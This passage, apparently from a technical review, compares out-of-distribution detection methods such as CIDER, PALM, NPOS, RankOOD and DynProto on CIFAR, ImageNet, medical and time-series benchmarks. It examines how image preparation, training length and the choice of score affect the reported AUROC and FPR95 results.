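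Image preparation may also explain much of the success on LSUN, which accounted for almost half of CIDER's gain. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, CIDER accepted 30% of the LSUN images in the main comparison and 91% of the corrected LSUN images. The acceptance rate rose from 10% to 77% for PALM, from 49% to 85% for KNN+, and from 60% to 87% for energy. CIDER did worse on the corrected images than softmax, which accepted 88%. Both sets of images show scenes from the same collection, so subject matter cannot explain such a large difference. Cropping could matter as well as shrinking, because a small piece of a large photograph may show only a patch of wall or carpet.

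Some older results are consistent with this. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier accepted 6% of iSUN scenes, fewer than any other method that Ming and colleagues compared. But it accepted 68% of LSUN scenes and 84% of Places365 scenes. These rates differ too much for the detector to have been recognising the images as scenes.

### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

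OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, compares many detectors on the same test images under similar conditions. For CIFAR networks, the near-OOD images come from Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, and the far-OOD images come from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. These networks are not tested on LSUN or iSUN.

The procedure for a network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is as follows:

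1. Train a ResNet-18 on the official training images for 100 epochs with cross-entropy. Methods that need their own training keep their official code and settings where possible.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the familiar test images for validation and keep the other 9,000 for the test.
3. Set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes as unfamiliar validation images, and leave those classes out of the test.
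4. Choose the detector's settings, and the best version of the network during training, using the validation images.
5. Compute AUROC on each unfamiliar set and average it separately over the near and far groups.
6. Repeat the training three times and report the mean and standard deviation.

Step 3 prevents the tuning on test data that affected ODIN's original results. It is still generous, because the validation images come from the same collection as one of the near-OOD test sets. The benchmark also provides outlier photographs for methods that train on them, with classes that don't overlap with the test classes. The first version of OpenOOD allowed overlap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge turned detection into ordinary classification for these methods.

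The protocol does not fully equalise training. A method with an official schedule of 500 epochs may train five times as long as the classifier behind the softmax and energy scores. The benchmark measures how well published methods work on common test images, but a difference between two methods is not necessarily due to the loss function.

### Results with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data

Lu and colleagues compare PALM with OpenOOD's published results. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, AUROC on near-OOD images is 80.9% for energy, 80.3% for softmax, 78.4% for NPOS, 76.9% for PALM and 73.1% for CIDER. On far-OOD images PALM leads with 93.0%, compared with 82.4% for KNN on an ordinary classifier, 82.3% for NPOS, 80.5% for CIDER, 79.8% for energy and 77.8% for softmax. PALM ranks seventh of the eleven methods in the table on these near-OOD images, although Lu and colleagues describe it as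 superior to earlier methods on both CIFAR datasets.

The near-OOD baselines in that table match those of Zhang and colleagues, so only PALM's figures are new. Lu and colleagues do not state which network they used for PALM's figures or how long they trained it. Their standard CIFAR-100 setup is a ResNet-34 trained for 500 epochs, while the softmax and energy baselines use a ResNet-18 trained for 100.

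PALM's other results are consistent with it having used the larger network here too. In the main tests it had an AUROC of 99.2% on SVHN, 92.5% on Textures and 84.7% on Places365. If those scores also apply here, its far-OOD average of 93.0% implies about 95% on MNIST, which is high but possible. The same calculation for its near-OOD average gives about 82% on Tiny ImageNet. If PALM did have a larger network and longer training, those advantages partly explain its lead on far-OOD images and make its deficit on near-OOD images more surprising.

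Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2026), in *RankOOD*, give a more detailed view of the benchmark in their comparison of a new method with 34 existing ones. The supplement to *RankOOD* lists results for each unfamiliar set, including CIDER but not PALM or NPOS. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, CIDER has an AUROC of 97.2% on SVHN, far above the 78.4% of softmax and the 82.0% of energy. It is also ahead on Textures, with 82.2% against 77.3% and 78.4%. On the other four sets it is behind both:

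- On MNIST, CIDER has 68.1%, softmax 76.1% and energy 79.2%.
- On Places365, CIDER has 74.4%, softmax 79.2% and energy 79.5%.
- On Tiny ImageNet, CIDER has 78.7%, softmax 82.1% and energy 82.8%.
- On CIFAR-10, CIDER has 67.6%, softmax 78.5% and energy 79.1%.

CIDER's lead over softmax in the far group depends entirely on SVHN. Without that set, its far average drops to 74.9%, below softmax's 77.5%. CIDER detects SVHN's house numbers almost perfectly but detects handwritten digits poorly, so it does not treat digits in general as unfamiliar. The photographed house numbers have colours, shadows and backgrounds, while the handwritten digits are white strokes on black, so success on one set does not predict success on the other.

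The most extreme case in the *RankOOD* supplement is the Mahalanobis score that combines several network layers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC is 98.2% on MNIST but 43.9% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which easily distinguish handwritten digits from photographs but help little in distinguishing one animal from another. A method can raise its average over far-OOD sets by detecting these simple differences as much as by recognising new objects.

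The supplement also reports FPR95, but its figures may not be comparable with those in the CIDER and PALM papers. Denipitiyage and colleagues define FPR95 with familiar images as positive, but they take their baselines from the benchmark, which uses the opposite definition. The supplement's figures appear to follow the benchmark's definition. For softmax with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.3% and an FPR95 of 59.7%. The supplement gives nearly the same AUROC, 91.5%, but an FPR95 of 25.8%, a difference that the change of definition alone could produce.

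### Why CIFAR-10 gives a different picture

On CIFAR-10, the prototype methods have higher AUROCs than softmax and energy on both the near-OOD and far-OOD images in the benchmark. PALM scores 93.0% on near-OOD images and 98.1% on far-OOD images, according to Lu and colleagues. CIDER scores 90.7% and 94.7%, NPOS 89.8% and 94.1%, energy 87.6% and 91.2%, and softmax 88.0% and 90.7%. CIDER beats softmax on all six unfamiliar sets and beats energy on all but MNIST.

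Much of this near-OOD advantage is available without retraining. KNN on an ordinary classifier has a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6%, 0.1 points below CIDER. In the older tests by Ming and colleagues, CIDER's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 0.7 points lower than KNN+'s. CIDER did better on LSUN and iSUN and slightly worse on the other three sets. Ming and colleagues say only that CIFAR-10 is much less challenging, which explains why good methods differ little but not why their order changes.

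Lower classifier accuracy is one likely reason that detectors miss more unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIDER labels 94.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 75.4% of CIFAR-100 test images. At the threshold used for FPR95, a detector rejects only 5% of familiar images. That is almost enough to reject every misclassified image on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, about 25% of test images are misclassified, so the detector must accept misclassified images amounting to at least 20% of the test set. These images often resemble no class clearly or resemble the wrong one, so a threshold loose enough to accept them also accepts many unfamiliar images.

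Another reason is that the two near-OOD tests differ in how closely the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learns ten broad classes of animals and vehicles, and most CIFAR-100 classes, such as apples, bottles and tulips, look like none of them. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 instead, most of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes have close relatives among the 100 familiar ones. The network has to reject trucks while accepting pickup trucks, and reject cats while accepting leopards and tigers. From the first test to the second, softmax's AUROC falls by about 9 points, from 87.2% to 78.5%, and CIDER's falls by about 22, from 89.5% to 67.6%.

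The reason CIDER's detection worsens more is less certain. With CIFAR-10, its ten prototypes leave at least 118 dimensions unused, and many unfamiliar images point partly along those dimensions. One hundred prototypes can leave as few as 28 unused. A network that spreads its classes over the available space may then place more unfamiliar images close to a prototype. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CIDER still detects house numbers extremely well with 100 classes.

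The number of training images per class may matter too, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and CIFAR-100 has 500. With fewer examples, a new image of a known class is more likely to land far from the training images, so distance becomes a less reliable sign that the class is new. The benchmark does not vary the number of classes and the number of images per class separately, so it cannot show which is responsible.

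### Standings in 2025 and 2026

RankOOD, from Denipitiyage and colleagues, belongs to the output-based family but retrains the classifier. It builds on the observation that a classifier's logits have a typical order for each predicted class. For an image of a dog, "cat" might usually come second and "ship" last. An unfamiliar image may get a high logit for "dog" without matching the rest of that order.

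The method first runs an ordinary classifier on the training images and counts how often each class appears at each rank. In an example with four classes, the classifier is run on 100 images of class 2 and ranks class 1 second 80 times, class 3 third 75 times and class 4 last 99 times. The typical order for class 2 is therefore 2, 1, 3, 4. When the counts conflict, the method uses optimisation to find the order with the highest total probability in which each class appears at most once.

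RankOOD then trains a network to reproduce these orders. For a ranking π and logits l, the probability of the whole order is

P(π | l) = Π_i exp(l_{π_i}) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(l_{π_j})

Each factor is a softmax over the classes not yet ranked. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, cat has a 67% probability of ranking first, and dog then has a 73% probability of ranking above truck, so the order cat, dog, truck has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability together with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For CIFAR-100, training uses only the ten highest and ten lowest ranks.

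RankOOD's warning score compares the logits of a new image with typical values at each rank and penalises classes that appear out of order. Its weights come from a regression on validation data that include unfamiliar images, so RankOOD uses these images more directly than a method that uses them only to choose one or two settings. Denipitiyage and colleagues found that softmax and energy scores worked about as well on the retrained network, so most of the improvement comes from the training, not the score.

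These are its AUROCs on the two CIFAR datasets, compared with some of the older methods in the same results:

- With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, RankOOD has 90.2% on near-OOD images and 93.2% on far-OOD images. CIDER is better on both, with 90.7% and 94.7%.
- With CIFAR-100, RankOOD has 80.7% and 83.6%, and CIDER has 73.1% and 80.5%.

Among the methods that use no outlier photographs, RankOOD has the highest near-OOD AUROC when ImageNet-200 is the familiar data. It also has the highest average across ImageNet-200 and the two CIFAR datasets, but it does not rank first on either CIFAR dataset alone. It trains for 500 epochs on CIFAR, five times as long as the benchmark's ordinary classifiers.

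LogitNorm leads the methods that use no outlier photographs on CIFAR-10, with 92.3% on near-OOD images and 96.7% on far-OOD images. It trains an ordinary classifier but fixes the length of the logit vector, so the network cannot reduce its loss just by making all the logits larger. In the *RankOOD* supplement, it beats CIDER on all six unfamiliar sets when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. PALM's reported averages are higher, at 93.0% and 98.1%, but the supplement does not include PALM.

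On CIFAR-100, scores that need no retraining give the best near-OOD results among methods that don't train on outlier photographs. Generalized entropy has an AUROC of 81.3%, the largest logit alone 81.1% and energy 80.9%. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest of these scores, has 80.3%, so years of work have raised the best AUROC on this test by about one point.

In the supplement, Generalized ODIN, a training method, has the highest far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 85.7%. It has the lowest average in the CIFAR-100 comparison by Ming and colleagues, at 71.0%. On Textures, which both comparisons include, it scores 89.6% in one and 69.4% in the other. Rankings from a single paper are therefore weak evidence, even when the datasets have the same names.

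Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of real unfamiliar photographs, does well on only one of the two near-OOD sets when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data. It scores 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet but 76.7% on CIFAR-10, below softmax's score, for an average of 88.3%. The training outliers and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, though from different classes. The network has probably learned to recognise that source, and this does not help it with photographs from elsewhere.

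*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) keeps the network and training procedure fixed and changes the training loss together with the score that suits it. Cross-entropy remains a strong baseline on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 under OpenOOD protocols. A prototype loss gives high classification accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets but does not consistently improve AUROC over cross-entropy. Triplet loss, which pulls an image toward one from its own class and away from one from another, has a substantially lower near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100. The prototype loss is general-purpose and lacks the additions that CIDER and PALM make for detection, so the study does not test those methods directly. Its results indicate that organising a network around prototypes is not enough by itself to improve its detection of unfamiliar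 images.

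## Results on larger images, with pretrained models and in other domains

On full-size photographs, prototype training still improves far-OOD detection but tends to worsen near-OOD detection. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best post-hoc scores on an ordinary network beat CIDER on both. Starting from a large pretrained model can matter more than the choice between the two families.

ImageNet classifiers usually take images 224 pixels wide, so researchers don't have to shrink the unfamiliar photographs to 32 pixels, the step that left artefacts in some CIFAR tests.

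### ImageNet under the OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for the 200-class version of ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 classes. The table shows AUROC in percent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Method | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
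| KNN, ordinary training | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| CIDER | 80.6 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 92.2 |
| NPOS | 79.4 / 94.5 | not run |

On ImageNet-200, NPOS has a higher far-OOD AUROC than any post-hoc score, but the lowest near-OOD AUROC in the table. Softmax with a fitted temperature has the highest near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc scores, at 83.7%. CIDER's far-OOD AUROC is half a point above softmax's, a difference well within CIDER's standard deviation of 1.7 points over three runs.

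On ImageNet-1K, CIDER is 7.0 points better than softmax on far-OOD images and 7.1 points worse on near-OOD images. Much of this pattern probably comes from its KNN score, because KNN on an ordinary network is 5.0 points better than softmax on far-OOD images and 4.9 points worse on near-OOD images. CIDER's training adds about 2 points to each difference, which is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues ran each ImageNet-1K method once.

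They ran seven of the fourteen training methods at full scale, including CIDER but not NPOS or PALM. They lacked the computing power for CSI, VOS and NPOS. They also left out the four methods that train on outlier photographs, because photographs that don't overlap with ImageNet or the test sets are hard to find. For the seven they ran, they used the original developers' networks where possible and otherwise fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs. They suggest that complicated training may need larger models or more time, so the results don't rule out a benefit from prototypes at this scale. LogitNorm, which has no prototypes and did very well on CIFAR-10, also scored below softmax on near-OOD images, at 74.6%.

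Changing how a classifier is trained can still improve detection on ImageNet. AugMix, which trains an ordinary classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. It also raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues think varied copies make a network rely less on incidental patterns, which unfamiliar images may share with a known class.

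All these figures come from tests in which the familiar photographs look like the training data. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the familiar test set, softmax's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most other detectors lost more than 10 points.

### Fine-tuning a ResNet on 100 classes

Lu and colleagues tested PALM on ImageNet-100 by fine-tuning only the last block of a pretrained ResNet-50, together with the projection head, for 10 epochs. The unfamiliar images included SUN, another collection of scenes. These are the FPR95 values, with average AUROC in the last row:

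| Unfamiliar images | SSD+ | KNN+ | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 30.34% | 41.85% | 42.26% | 42.37% |
| Places | 34.38% | 44.41% | 42.81% | 41.22% |
| Textures | 26.49% | 26.60% | 19.31% | 17.02% |
| iNaturalist | 38.19% | 38.54% | 45.49% | 32.08% |
| Average FPR95 | 32.35% | 37.85% | 37.47% | 33.17% |
| Average AUROC | 92.60% | 92.72% | 93.12% | 94.11% |

SSD+ has the lowest average FPR95 and PALM the highest average AUROC. PALM does better on textures and plants, while SSD+ misses far fewer unfamiliar images of scenes. Both use the Mahalanobis score, so the difference comes from training.

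CIDER's average FPR95 is only 0.4 points lower than KNN+'s, compared with 13.3 points in the original CIFAR-100 tests. The gain may be so small because most of the network is frozen, which limits how much a new loss can change the features. The choice of score matters more here. According to Lu and colleagues, SSD+ and KNN+ share the same training loss, yet their averages differ by 5.5 points. The comparison has no softmax or energy results, so it doesn't show whether any of the four methods improves on an ordinary classifier.

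### Class names as prototypes

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A user can therefore make a prototype for a class without any training images of it, by encoding a phrase that contains the class name, such as "a photo of a dog".

Maximum concept matching (MCM), a method from 2022, detects unfamiliar inputs using these text prototypes, which were not trained for the task. It treats the cosine similarities between an image and the class names as logits and, like NPOS at test time, takes the maximum softmax probability, the oldest output-based score.

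It also keeps the main weakness of softmax, which has to divide 100% among the known classes. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.20 to "truck". At a temperature of 0.01, "cat" gets more than 99.9%. A later method, NegLabel, adds words unrelated to the known classes and uses the known classes' combined share as the score. If "fox" is an added word with a similarity of 0.30, that share drops to 12%.

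*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with CLIP and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On four far-OOD sets of plants, scenes and textures, the average FPR95 was 42.6% for MCM and 25.4% for NegLabel. On the near-OOD sets NINCO and SSB-hard, the averages were 84.7% and 77.8%, respectively. NegLabel's extra words help less there, perhaps because few of them describe the unfamiliar image better than the name of a closely related known class does.

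CLIP's advantage over an ordinary classifier is also limited to far-OOD images in these tests. MCM had a higher average AUROC than softmax on a ResNet-50 on the far sets (90.7% against 82.8%), but a lower one on the near sets (68.8% against 76.1%). Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP brought a substantial improvement on far-OOD images and no clear result on near-OOD ones. They compared it with a supervised network of the same design, so a difference in architecture does not explain the pattern.

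### Fine-tuning CLIP with NPOS

Tao and colleagues also compared NPOS with post-hoc scores in their CLIP experiments. For the post-hoc scores, they fine-tuned the same two blocks of the image encoder as for NPOS, but used cross-entropy and an ordinary last layer. VOS+ is NPOS with Gaussian outliers. All results are averages over the same four sets of plant, scene and texture images that Lu and colleagues used.

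| Method | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no fine-tuning | 24.72% | 95.76% | 43.55% | 90.62% |
| Softmax | 41.87% | 92.98% | 67.31% | 80.64% |
| Energy | 19.27% | 94.99% | 47.67% | 88.90% |
| KNN | 17.91% | 95.16% | 42.19% | 90.97% |
| VOS+ | 15.08% | 96.77% | 41.32% | 91.19% |
| NPOS | 5.76% | 98.74% | 37.93% | 91.22% |

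Tao and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between softmax and NPOS with 100 classes. Replacing softmax with KNN on the ordinarily fine-tuned network closes two-thirds of that gap. NPOS still leads KNN by 12 points, or by about 10 using its five-run average, so its training clearly helps in this test.

With 1,000 classes, NPOS's lead over KNN falls to 4.3 points in FPR95 and 0.25 points in AUROC. The remaining lead comes from plants and textures:

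- On iNaturalist, NPOS has an FPR95 of 16.6% and KNN 29.2%.
- On Textures, NPOS has 46.1% and KNN 64.4%.
- On SUN, NPOS has 43.8% and KNN 35.6%.
- On Places, NPOS has 45.3% and KNN 39.6%.

Even CLIP without fine-tuning misses fewer scenes than NPOS, at 39.2% on SUN and 44.9% on Places. VOS+ also does better than NPOS on both scene sets, but worse on the plant and texture sets. The NPOS outliers therefore seem to improve detection of plants and textures but worsen detection of scenes.

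Fine-tuning CLIP with NPOS also raises ImageNet-1K accuracy from 68.5% to 79.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning gives 79.6%, so a user who needs an accurate classifier would fine-tune CLIP anyway. They would then choose between NPOS and a post-hoc score such as KNN.

Pretraining accounts for much of NPOS's success on ImageNet-100. When Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 from scratch, the average FPR95 was 31.1% for NPOS, 50.1% for KNN, 70.1% for energy and 79.1% for softmax. NPOS trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary classifier for 100, which may have widened the gap. CLIP without fine-tuning did better than all of these networks, although its architecture is different. With a larger CLIP model, FPR95 fell further, to 18.3% for MCM and 4.7% for NPOS.

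Fine-tuning two blocks also takes much less computation than training a whole network. This explains how Tao and colleagues could report ImageNet-1K results for NPOS while Zhang and colleagues found that NPOS needed too much computation to run.

### DINOv2 and other strong features

Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to train a linear classifier on fixed features from DINOv2, which had learned them without labels. They compared it with a fully supervised network of the same design, computing detection scores from each model's outputs. The DINOv2 classifier was more accurate and detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better, without prototype training.

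Tests with pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 measure something slightly different from tests with a network trained only on ImageNet, because the encoders' much larger training sets probably include many of the "unfamiliar" classes. An encoder trained on images of foxes may place them away from dogs, even if the classifier has no label for foxes. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how well the same model would detect something rare or entirely new.

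A more accurate network does not always give better warning scores. Zhang and colleagues found that two vision transformers with about 81% accuracy had no clear advantage in detection over a ResNet-50 with 76%. Results from Wu and colleagues show how strongly some scores depend on the network. These are average FPR95 values on the four far-OOD sets:

| Network | Softmax | Energy | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
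| ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 57.5% | 22.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.8% | 67.4% | 99.6% |
| Swin-B | 63.1% | 74.0% | 99.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 60.1% | 91.2% | 98.7% |

ASH is by far the best of the three methods on the ResNet but worse than random guessing on the other networks. Energy beats softmax only on the ResNet. The strong post-hoc results in the OpenOOD table therefore apply to ResNets, not to ImageNet models in general. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, which also doesn't use prototype training, has outperformed energy on newer networks.

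### Prototypes for unfamiliar images

CIDER and PALM build prototypes only for known classes. DynProto, by Wu and colleagues, also builds prototypes for unfamiliar images while the detector is in use. It relies on the observation that unfamiliar images with the same predicted class often look alike. If a classifier mistakes several unfamiliar foxes for dogs, the foxes easiest to flag can help identify the rest.

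The method needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Average the training features of each known class to get one familiar prototype per class.
2. Give each known class an empty cache with room for 30 feature vectors.
3. For the first five batches of 512 test images, compute an ordinary warning score, such as softmax or MCM. If an image scores below the lowest 5% of training images, store its features in the cache of its predicted class.
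4. Group similar vectors within each cache and average each group to get an unfamiliar prototype.
5. After the first five batches, use the new score below to decide which images to store. Each batch gets its own threshold, placed so that the scores on either side vary as little as possible.

When a cache is full, a new vector replaces the oldest. Let s be the cosine similarity between an image and a prototype. If A is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the familiar prototypes and B is the same sum over the unfamiliar ones, the warning score is

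S(x) = A / (A + K·B)

Wu and colleagues set K to 5, so an image scores 1/6 when A = B and 2/3 when A = 10B. The formula is the same as NegLabel's except for the factor K and the use of average image features instead of words.

With CLIP and ImageNet, DynProto's FPR95 averaged 9.5% on the far-OOD sets and 44.3% on the near-OOD sets. Over all six sets, it averaged 21.1%, compared with 33.7% for the best earlier method. (The abstract reports an improvement of 11.6 points, but the difference between these figures is 12.6.) On the four networks in the table above, DynProto's far-OOD average ranged from 18.7% to 20.6%, so it depends much less on architecture than energy or ASH do.

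Most of the gain comes from collecting test images rather than grouping them into prototypes. Storing the test images' features and comparing each new image with them lowered FPR95 from 42.6% to 9.8% on far-OOD images and from 84.7% to 48.1% on near-OOD images. Grouping the features into prototypes lowered it by a further 0.3 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively.

DynProto therefore needs a steady supply of unfamiliar images. Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images, using Textures as the unfamiliar set:

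| Familiar to unfamiliar | DynProto FPR95 | NegLabel FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 5.8% | 42.1% |
| 50:1 | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| 100:1 | 29.2% | 43.8% |
| 500:1 | 67.0% | 44.4% |

When unfamiliar images are rare, familiar ones, such as photos of dogs, fill more of the caches, and the detector starts to treat them as examples of unfamiliar images. With 500 familiar images for every unfamiliar one, adding images of pure noise to the test data reduced FPR95 from 67.0% to 39.0%, only slightly better than NegLabel.

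The same dependence may affect the near-OOD results, because SSB-hard is much larger than NINCO. If Wu and colleagues mixed each set with all 50,000 ImageNet test images, about half the images in the SSB-hard test were unfamiliar, compared with about a tenth in the NINCO test. DynProto's lead over the next-best CLIP method was 33 points on SSB-hard and 6 on NINCO.

DynProto learns from test images, so it uses information that most of the other detectors in this comparison lack, since they score each image separately. It still beat the other methods that learn from test images, the best of which averaged 35.1% with CLIP. Wu and colleagues did not compare it with CIDER, PALM or NPOS. The results show that prototypes can be useful at ImageNet scale without shaping the feature space, but they don't show whether shaping it first would improve performance further.

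### Medical and satellite images

Medical tests favour scores computed from features over scores computed from class outputs. *OpenMIBOOD* covers three kinds of medical data:

- Cell images from tissue slides, where the near-OOD images show cells from other types of cancer.
- Video frames from gallbladder operations, where the near-OOD images show other surgical instruments.
- Brain MRI scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, where the near-OOD images include scans of strokes and tumours.

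The benchmark's average AUROC for each type of score was:

| Source of the score | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and outputs combined | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| Class outputs | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

Output-based scores did about as well as guessing on all three. The small number of classes may be one reason. The brain-scan classifier has only two classes, so its output for each scan is just two numbers, which can hold little information about what makes a tumour unusual. These averages cover many methods, so they support measuring features in general, not prototype training in particular.

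The ranking of methods also changes with the kind of image. The Mahalanobis score that combines several layers was among the four best methods on stroke and tumour scans, where all four had AUROCs above 93%. In the OpenOOD tests on ImageNet-1K, the same score had a near-OOD AUROC of 49.7%. On the brain scans, the early layers it uses may pick up differences between hospitals and scanners as well as between healthy and diseased brains, so a high AUROC there doesn't prove that the detector recognised the disease.

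Wu and colleagues tested DynProto on two other specialised datasets. With satellite images as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 18.3%, compared with 64.9% for NegLabel. With a COVID-19 imaging dataset, it was 17.7%, compared with 50.3% for NegLabel. NegLabel's word list may suit these images poorly, which would give a method based on image features an advantage. The unfamiliar images were also quite different from the familiar ones, with everyday photographs used for the satellite test and CT scans and bone X-rays for the COVID-19 test.

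### Time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests CIDER on sensor recordings, such as heart signals and body movements. The study uses 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single signals and UEA for several signals recorded together. Each dataset serves in turn as the familiar data, with the others as unfamiliar data. Near-OOD datasets come from the same kind of sensor. All the methods use the same basic network design, and these are their near-OOD FPR95 values:

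| Method | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| KNN+ | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| SSD+ with Mahalanobis++ | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| CIDER | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| HyperTF | 12.9% | 6.1% |

Replacing softmax with a distance score reduces FPR95 by more than 40 points, even with ordinary training. CIDER lowers it by a further 0.4 points on UCR and 4.4 on UEA, but both contrastive methods without prototypes lower it more. CIDER classifies better than those two methods, with an F1 score of 78.9% on UCR, compared with 67.5%.

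HyperTF, the study's own method, has one encoder for the signal over time and another for its frequencies. The encoders share a set of class prototypes, and training also encourages the two embeddings of a recording to point in the same direction. In one HyperTF network that had also trained on outlier recordings, the softmax and energy scores were unreliable despite the prototype-based training. Near-OOD FPR95 was 84.6% with softmax and 72.4% with energy, compared with 7.6% with KNN and 4.9% with Mahalanobis++.

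The study also added parts of the method one at a time on UEA. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with cross-entropy over cosine similarities to prototypes, which is essentially CIDER's compactness loss, lowered KNN's near-OOD FPR95 from 20.7% to 11.6%. With Mahalanobis++, the same change lowered it only from 11.2% to 9.1%, so switching to a better score had already provided much of the benefit. Adding CIDER's dispersion loss to a later version raised FPR95 from 10.2% to 12.5% with KNN and from 5.9% to 6.5% with Mahalanobis++.

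The unfamiliar recordings all come from different datasets than the familiar ones, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in equipment or preparation instead of new classes. The study treats such differences as part of the detection problem because they also occur in practice. It cites a 2025 benchmark that took familiar and unfamiliar classes from the same dataset. Many post-hoc scores performed poorly there too, and methods based on deep features performed better.

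## How much of the gain comes from the prototype loss

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, replacing SupCon with CIDER's loss lowers average FPR95 by 13 points under the KNN score and by 23 points under the Mahalanobis score. This is the fairest test of the prototype loss in the original papers, because both networks trained for 500 epochs with the same main settings. The gain is roughly half of CIDER's lead over an ordinary classifier. The rest comes from some mixture of contrastive training, a longer schedule and more varied training images, whose effects those papers don't separate.

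### The loss and the score

The table shows average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 over the same five unfamiliar sets, with a ResNet-34 throughout.

| Training | Epochs | KNN score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100 (KNN), 200 (Mahalanobis) | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| SupCon | 500 | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| CIDER | 500 | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| PALM | 500 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The SupCon and CIDER results come from Ming and colleagues, and the PALM results from Lu and colleagues. In the cross-entropy row, the KNN figure comes from Tao and colleagues and the Mahalanobis figure from Ming and colleagues.

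Under the KNN score, FPR95 falls by 16.3 points from cross-entropy to SupCon and by another 13.3 points from SupCon to CIDER. Under the Mahalanobis score, it falls by 13.0 and then 22.8 points. The prototype loss therefore accounts for 45% of CIDER's lead over cross-entropy with KNN and 64% with Mahalanobis. CIDER's gains over SupCon shrink to 8.5 points with KNN and 11.4 points with Mahalanobis when LSUN is excluded. Image preparation may explain much of CIDER's success on that dataset.

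SupCon does 6.9 points better with KNN than with Mahalanobis, while CIDER does 2.5 points better with Mahalanobis. This is probably because CIDER's loss gathers each class around a single direction, which a class mean describes well. When each network uses its better score, CIDER leads by 15.8 points. It also stayed ahead of SupCon when Ming and colleagues changed the batch size or used a ResNet-50.

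Having a reference vector for each class is not enough by itself to produce the gain. ProxyAnchor, which learns such vectors but doesn't spread them apart, had an average FPR95 of 66.0% in the same comparison. Cross-entropy combined with SimCLR's contrastive loss reached 59.6% without prototypes.

The most important missing result is for a cross-entropy network trained for 500 epochs on the same augmented images as CIDER. The closest substitute is the network Ming and colleagues trained with only the compactness loss, which is cross-entropy over cosine similarities. Its average AUROC was 85.7%, compared with 82.6% for energy on the ordinary classifier and 87.7% for full CIDER. About three of the five points that CIDER gained over energy therefore did not require the dispersion loss, though some of those three may come from switching from energy to the KNN score.

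Ming and colleagues don't report softmax or energy scores for the CIDER network, although the similarities to its prototypes could serve as logits. Their results therefore don't show whether the loss improves the embedding for every kind of score or only for distance-based scores.

### Longer training and other differences

The classifiers used for the softmax and energy results trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 100 on CIFAR-10, while the contrastive networks, including CIDER, trained for 500 on both. CIDER also uses two altered views of each image per epoch. If the classifiers use one, CIDER processes five times as many images during training on CIFAR-100 and ten times as many on CIFAR-10.

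The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differs. It starts at 0.1 and drops in three stages for the ordinary classifiers, but starts at 0.5 and declines smoothly for CIDER. Ming and colleagues found that CIDER did worse with a starting rate of 0.1, but they did not test whether the ordinary classifiers would do better with CIDER's schedule.

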